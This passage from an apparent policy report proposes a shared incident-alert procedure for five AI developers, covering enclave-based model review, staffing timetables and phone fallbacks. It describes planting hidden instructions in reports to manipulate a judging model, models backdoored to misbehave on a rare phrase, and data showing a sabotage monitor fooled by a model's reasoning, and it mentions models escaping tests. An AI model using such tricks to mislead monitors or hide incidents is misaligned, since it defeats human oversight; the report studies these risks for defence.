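Programmers have since built a working prototype around an openly available model in an enclave. Both parties sign a plan that sets out the inputs, every step of the program, every instruction to the model, and the outputs. Ordinary code can then limit the output to a single yes or no. If the model wrongly accuses a party, that party can submit more evidence inside the enclave, and a public log records each appeal so that others can spot repeated attempts to change the result. The prototype runs example plans from start to finish, but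 its makers do not consider it ready for regular use.

#### Reports written to mislead the model

A developer could write a report that manipulates the model reading it, for example by hiding instructions in what looks like a log entry. If the model is openly available, the developer can practise on an identical copy until the trick works. Keeping the model secret makes practice harder, but then the other bloc cannot examine it. The model's makers could have trained it to raise a false alarm whenever a report shows that a rival uses a certain technique, which would leak that fact through the agreed answer.

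A test in Anthropic's assessment suggests how easily a written explanation can sway a model. The company gave the records of the break-ins to an AI monitor that looks for sabotage and unusually reckless behaviour. The monitor flagged about 50% of Mythos 5's actions when it could not read the model's reasoning, but only about 1% when it could, because the reasoning persuaded it that the targets were simulated. Anthropic found no sign that Mythos 5 had been trying to evade oversight, so a developer that set out to deceive the monitor would presumably mislead it at least as effectively.

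Removing every explanation is also unsafe. The same monitor would have caught the research model's case only because that model's own writing identified the harm it was doing. Investigators would need to run the monitor both with and without the explanations and look closely when the verdicts differ.

#### Errors and disputes over the model

Other automated checks had mixed results. A filter that normally blocks dangerous actions in Anthropic's coding tool would have stopped 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. The company's filters against hacking flagged more than 40% of the steps in every case, but Anthropic leaves them off during these tests because they raise too many false alarms on legitimate security testing. New monitors built to detect such escapes caught them reliably, but nobody can build a monitor for a kind of incident they haven't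 thought of yet.

The wording of a question also matters. When the investigators asked the models about their situation, "What's going on?" often drew a different answer from a direct question about whether the internet was real. Two blocs that agreed on which model to use could therefore still disagree over how to word its instructions.

They may not agree on which model to use. D and E would have reason to distrust a model from the first country, even after thousands of tests, because its makers could have trained it to misbehave only when a report contains a rare phrase. One suggested remedy is to use five models from companies in five countries and release only what a majority supports, so three would have to collude to leak anything. This again requires neutral parties that both blocs trust.

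Finally, nobody can hold a model responsible for a bad decision, so a person has to adopt its verdict before anyone acts on it.

A language model should therefore help with triage but not make the final decision. It could bring a case to people's attention but never close one that a person or another model has raised. If each bloc supplies a model for a jointly guarded enclave, and people review every case that either model raises, neither bloc can hide an incident by rigging its own model. People would have to review at most the sum of the two models' false alarms.

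Each developer can get much of the benefit without an enclave by using its own model to search its own records, as Anthropic did with its 9.2 million flagged records. Its secrets then stay inside the company, and the blocs do not have to agree on a model.

### A timetable for the five developers

The weekly alert needs people in named roles. Each developer has a duty analyst who knows its records and is on call at all times. Each bloc has an assessor and a government contact. The assessor is an experienced security engineer with the authority to call an alert false or serious, and the government contact can wake officials. All of them have deputies. The officers in charge of the two servers deal with technical faults and have no say in what an alert means.

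| Time after the alert | What machines do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| The day before | Each developer's own model sorts its records and drafts entries | The duty analyst reads each draft and accepts or rejects it |
| 0:00 | The servers send "alert" to all five analysts and both assessors | |
| 0:15 | Software calls the deputy of anyone who has not replied | Analysts and assessors confirm that they are at work |
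| 0:45 | | Each analyst tells the assessors whether the developer's entry still stands, without giving the number |
| 1:00 | An extra private set intersection compares recent indicators | Analysts with a match decide what to tell the assessors |
| 2:00 | | The assessors speak by phone and choose "false alarm", "watch" or "emergency" |
| 2:30 | | In an emergency, they wake the government contacts, send temporary advice and request any sealed records they need |
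| 4:30 | Software releases the parts that the key holders have approved | Analysts use them to check their own systems |
| 24:00 | | The assessors renew, change or withdraw the advice and sign their reasons |

The analyst's check on the day before serves the same purpose as the health departments' confirmation of infections in exposure notification. The two hours between 2:30 and 4:30 are the notice period for sealed records. The rules should provide for the extra intersection in advance, so that nobody can demand one just to learn more about a rival.

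If the assessors disagree, the more serious of their two choices should apply for 24 hours. Otherwise either bloc could block a warning by rejecting it. An assessor could misuse this rule to disrupt rivals, so the temporary advice should impose little burden and be easy to reverse, such as pausing one kind of test or checking the logs for a certain afternoon. Shutting down a product for a week should require both assessors to agree, or the developer to decide on its own.

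The 2026 cases suggest that such advice can come quickly. Anthropic stopped its tests on the first day of its search, weeks before it had worked out what the models believed. Similarly, as soon as two developers had matched the name of a testing firm, the assessors could advise everyone to pause that firm's exercises and leave investigators to determine later whether a model had deceived itself.

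The Frontier Model Forum warns that tight reporting deadlines produce unreliable reports if they are set as though the root cause were already known. The assessors' first message should therefore contain only what they know, what they suspect and when they will write again. The Forum also advises companies to build on the staff and procedures they already have for other incidents, and to rehearse escalating cases to more senior people.

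Staffing is expensive. Keeping one post staffed for all 168 hours of the week takes at least five people, allowing for holidays and illness, so having five analysts and two assessors on duty at all times would require about 35. Using on-call staff who sleep at home would cut this number considerably, and large developers could probably add the analysts' work to the duties of their existing security teams.

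#### If the machine fails

If no answer arrives within 30 minutes of the weekly deadline, the server officers retry once, using only the counts the developers have already submitted.

If the retry fails, the assessors telephone the five analysts. Each analyst answers with one of three agreed words: "quiet", "unusual" or "serious". The answers reveal more about each developer than the normal alert would, but they don't reveal exact counts. The assessors treat a developer they can't reach as "unusual" and keep trying. If two or more developers answer "unusual" or any answers "serious", the timetable continues from the assessors' call. If the telephone lines between the blocs are down, the government contacts pass messages through the two governments' incident channel or their embassies.

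An analyst must also be able to start the procedure by telephone without waiting for the weekly run, because a single grave incident may not bring the count to 12, and an event like the messages between D's agents may not be counted at all. The phone numbers and the three words should be on paper, since a serious incident could take down the computers that hold them. The monthly drill for key holders is a good time to practise this, sometimes with a server switched off and sometimes with an alert that turns out to be false.
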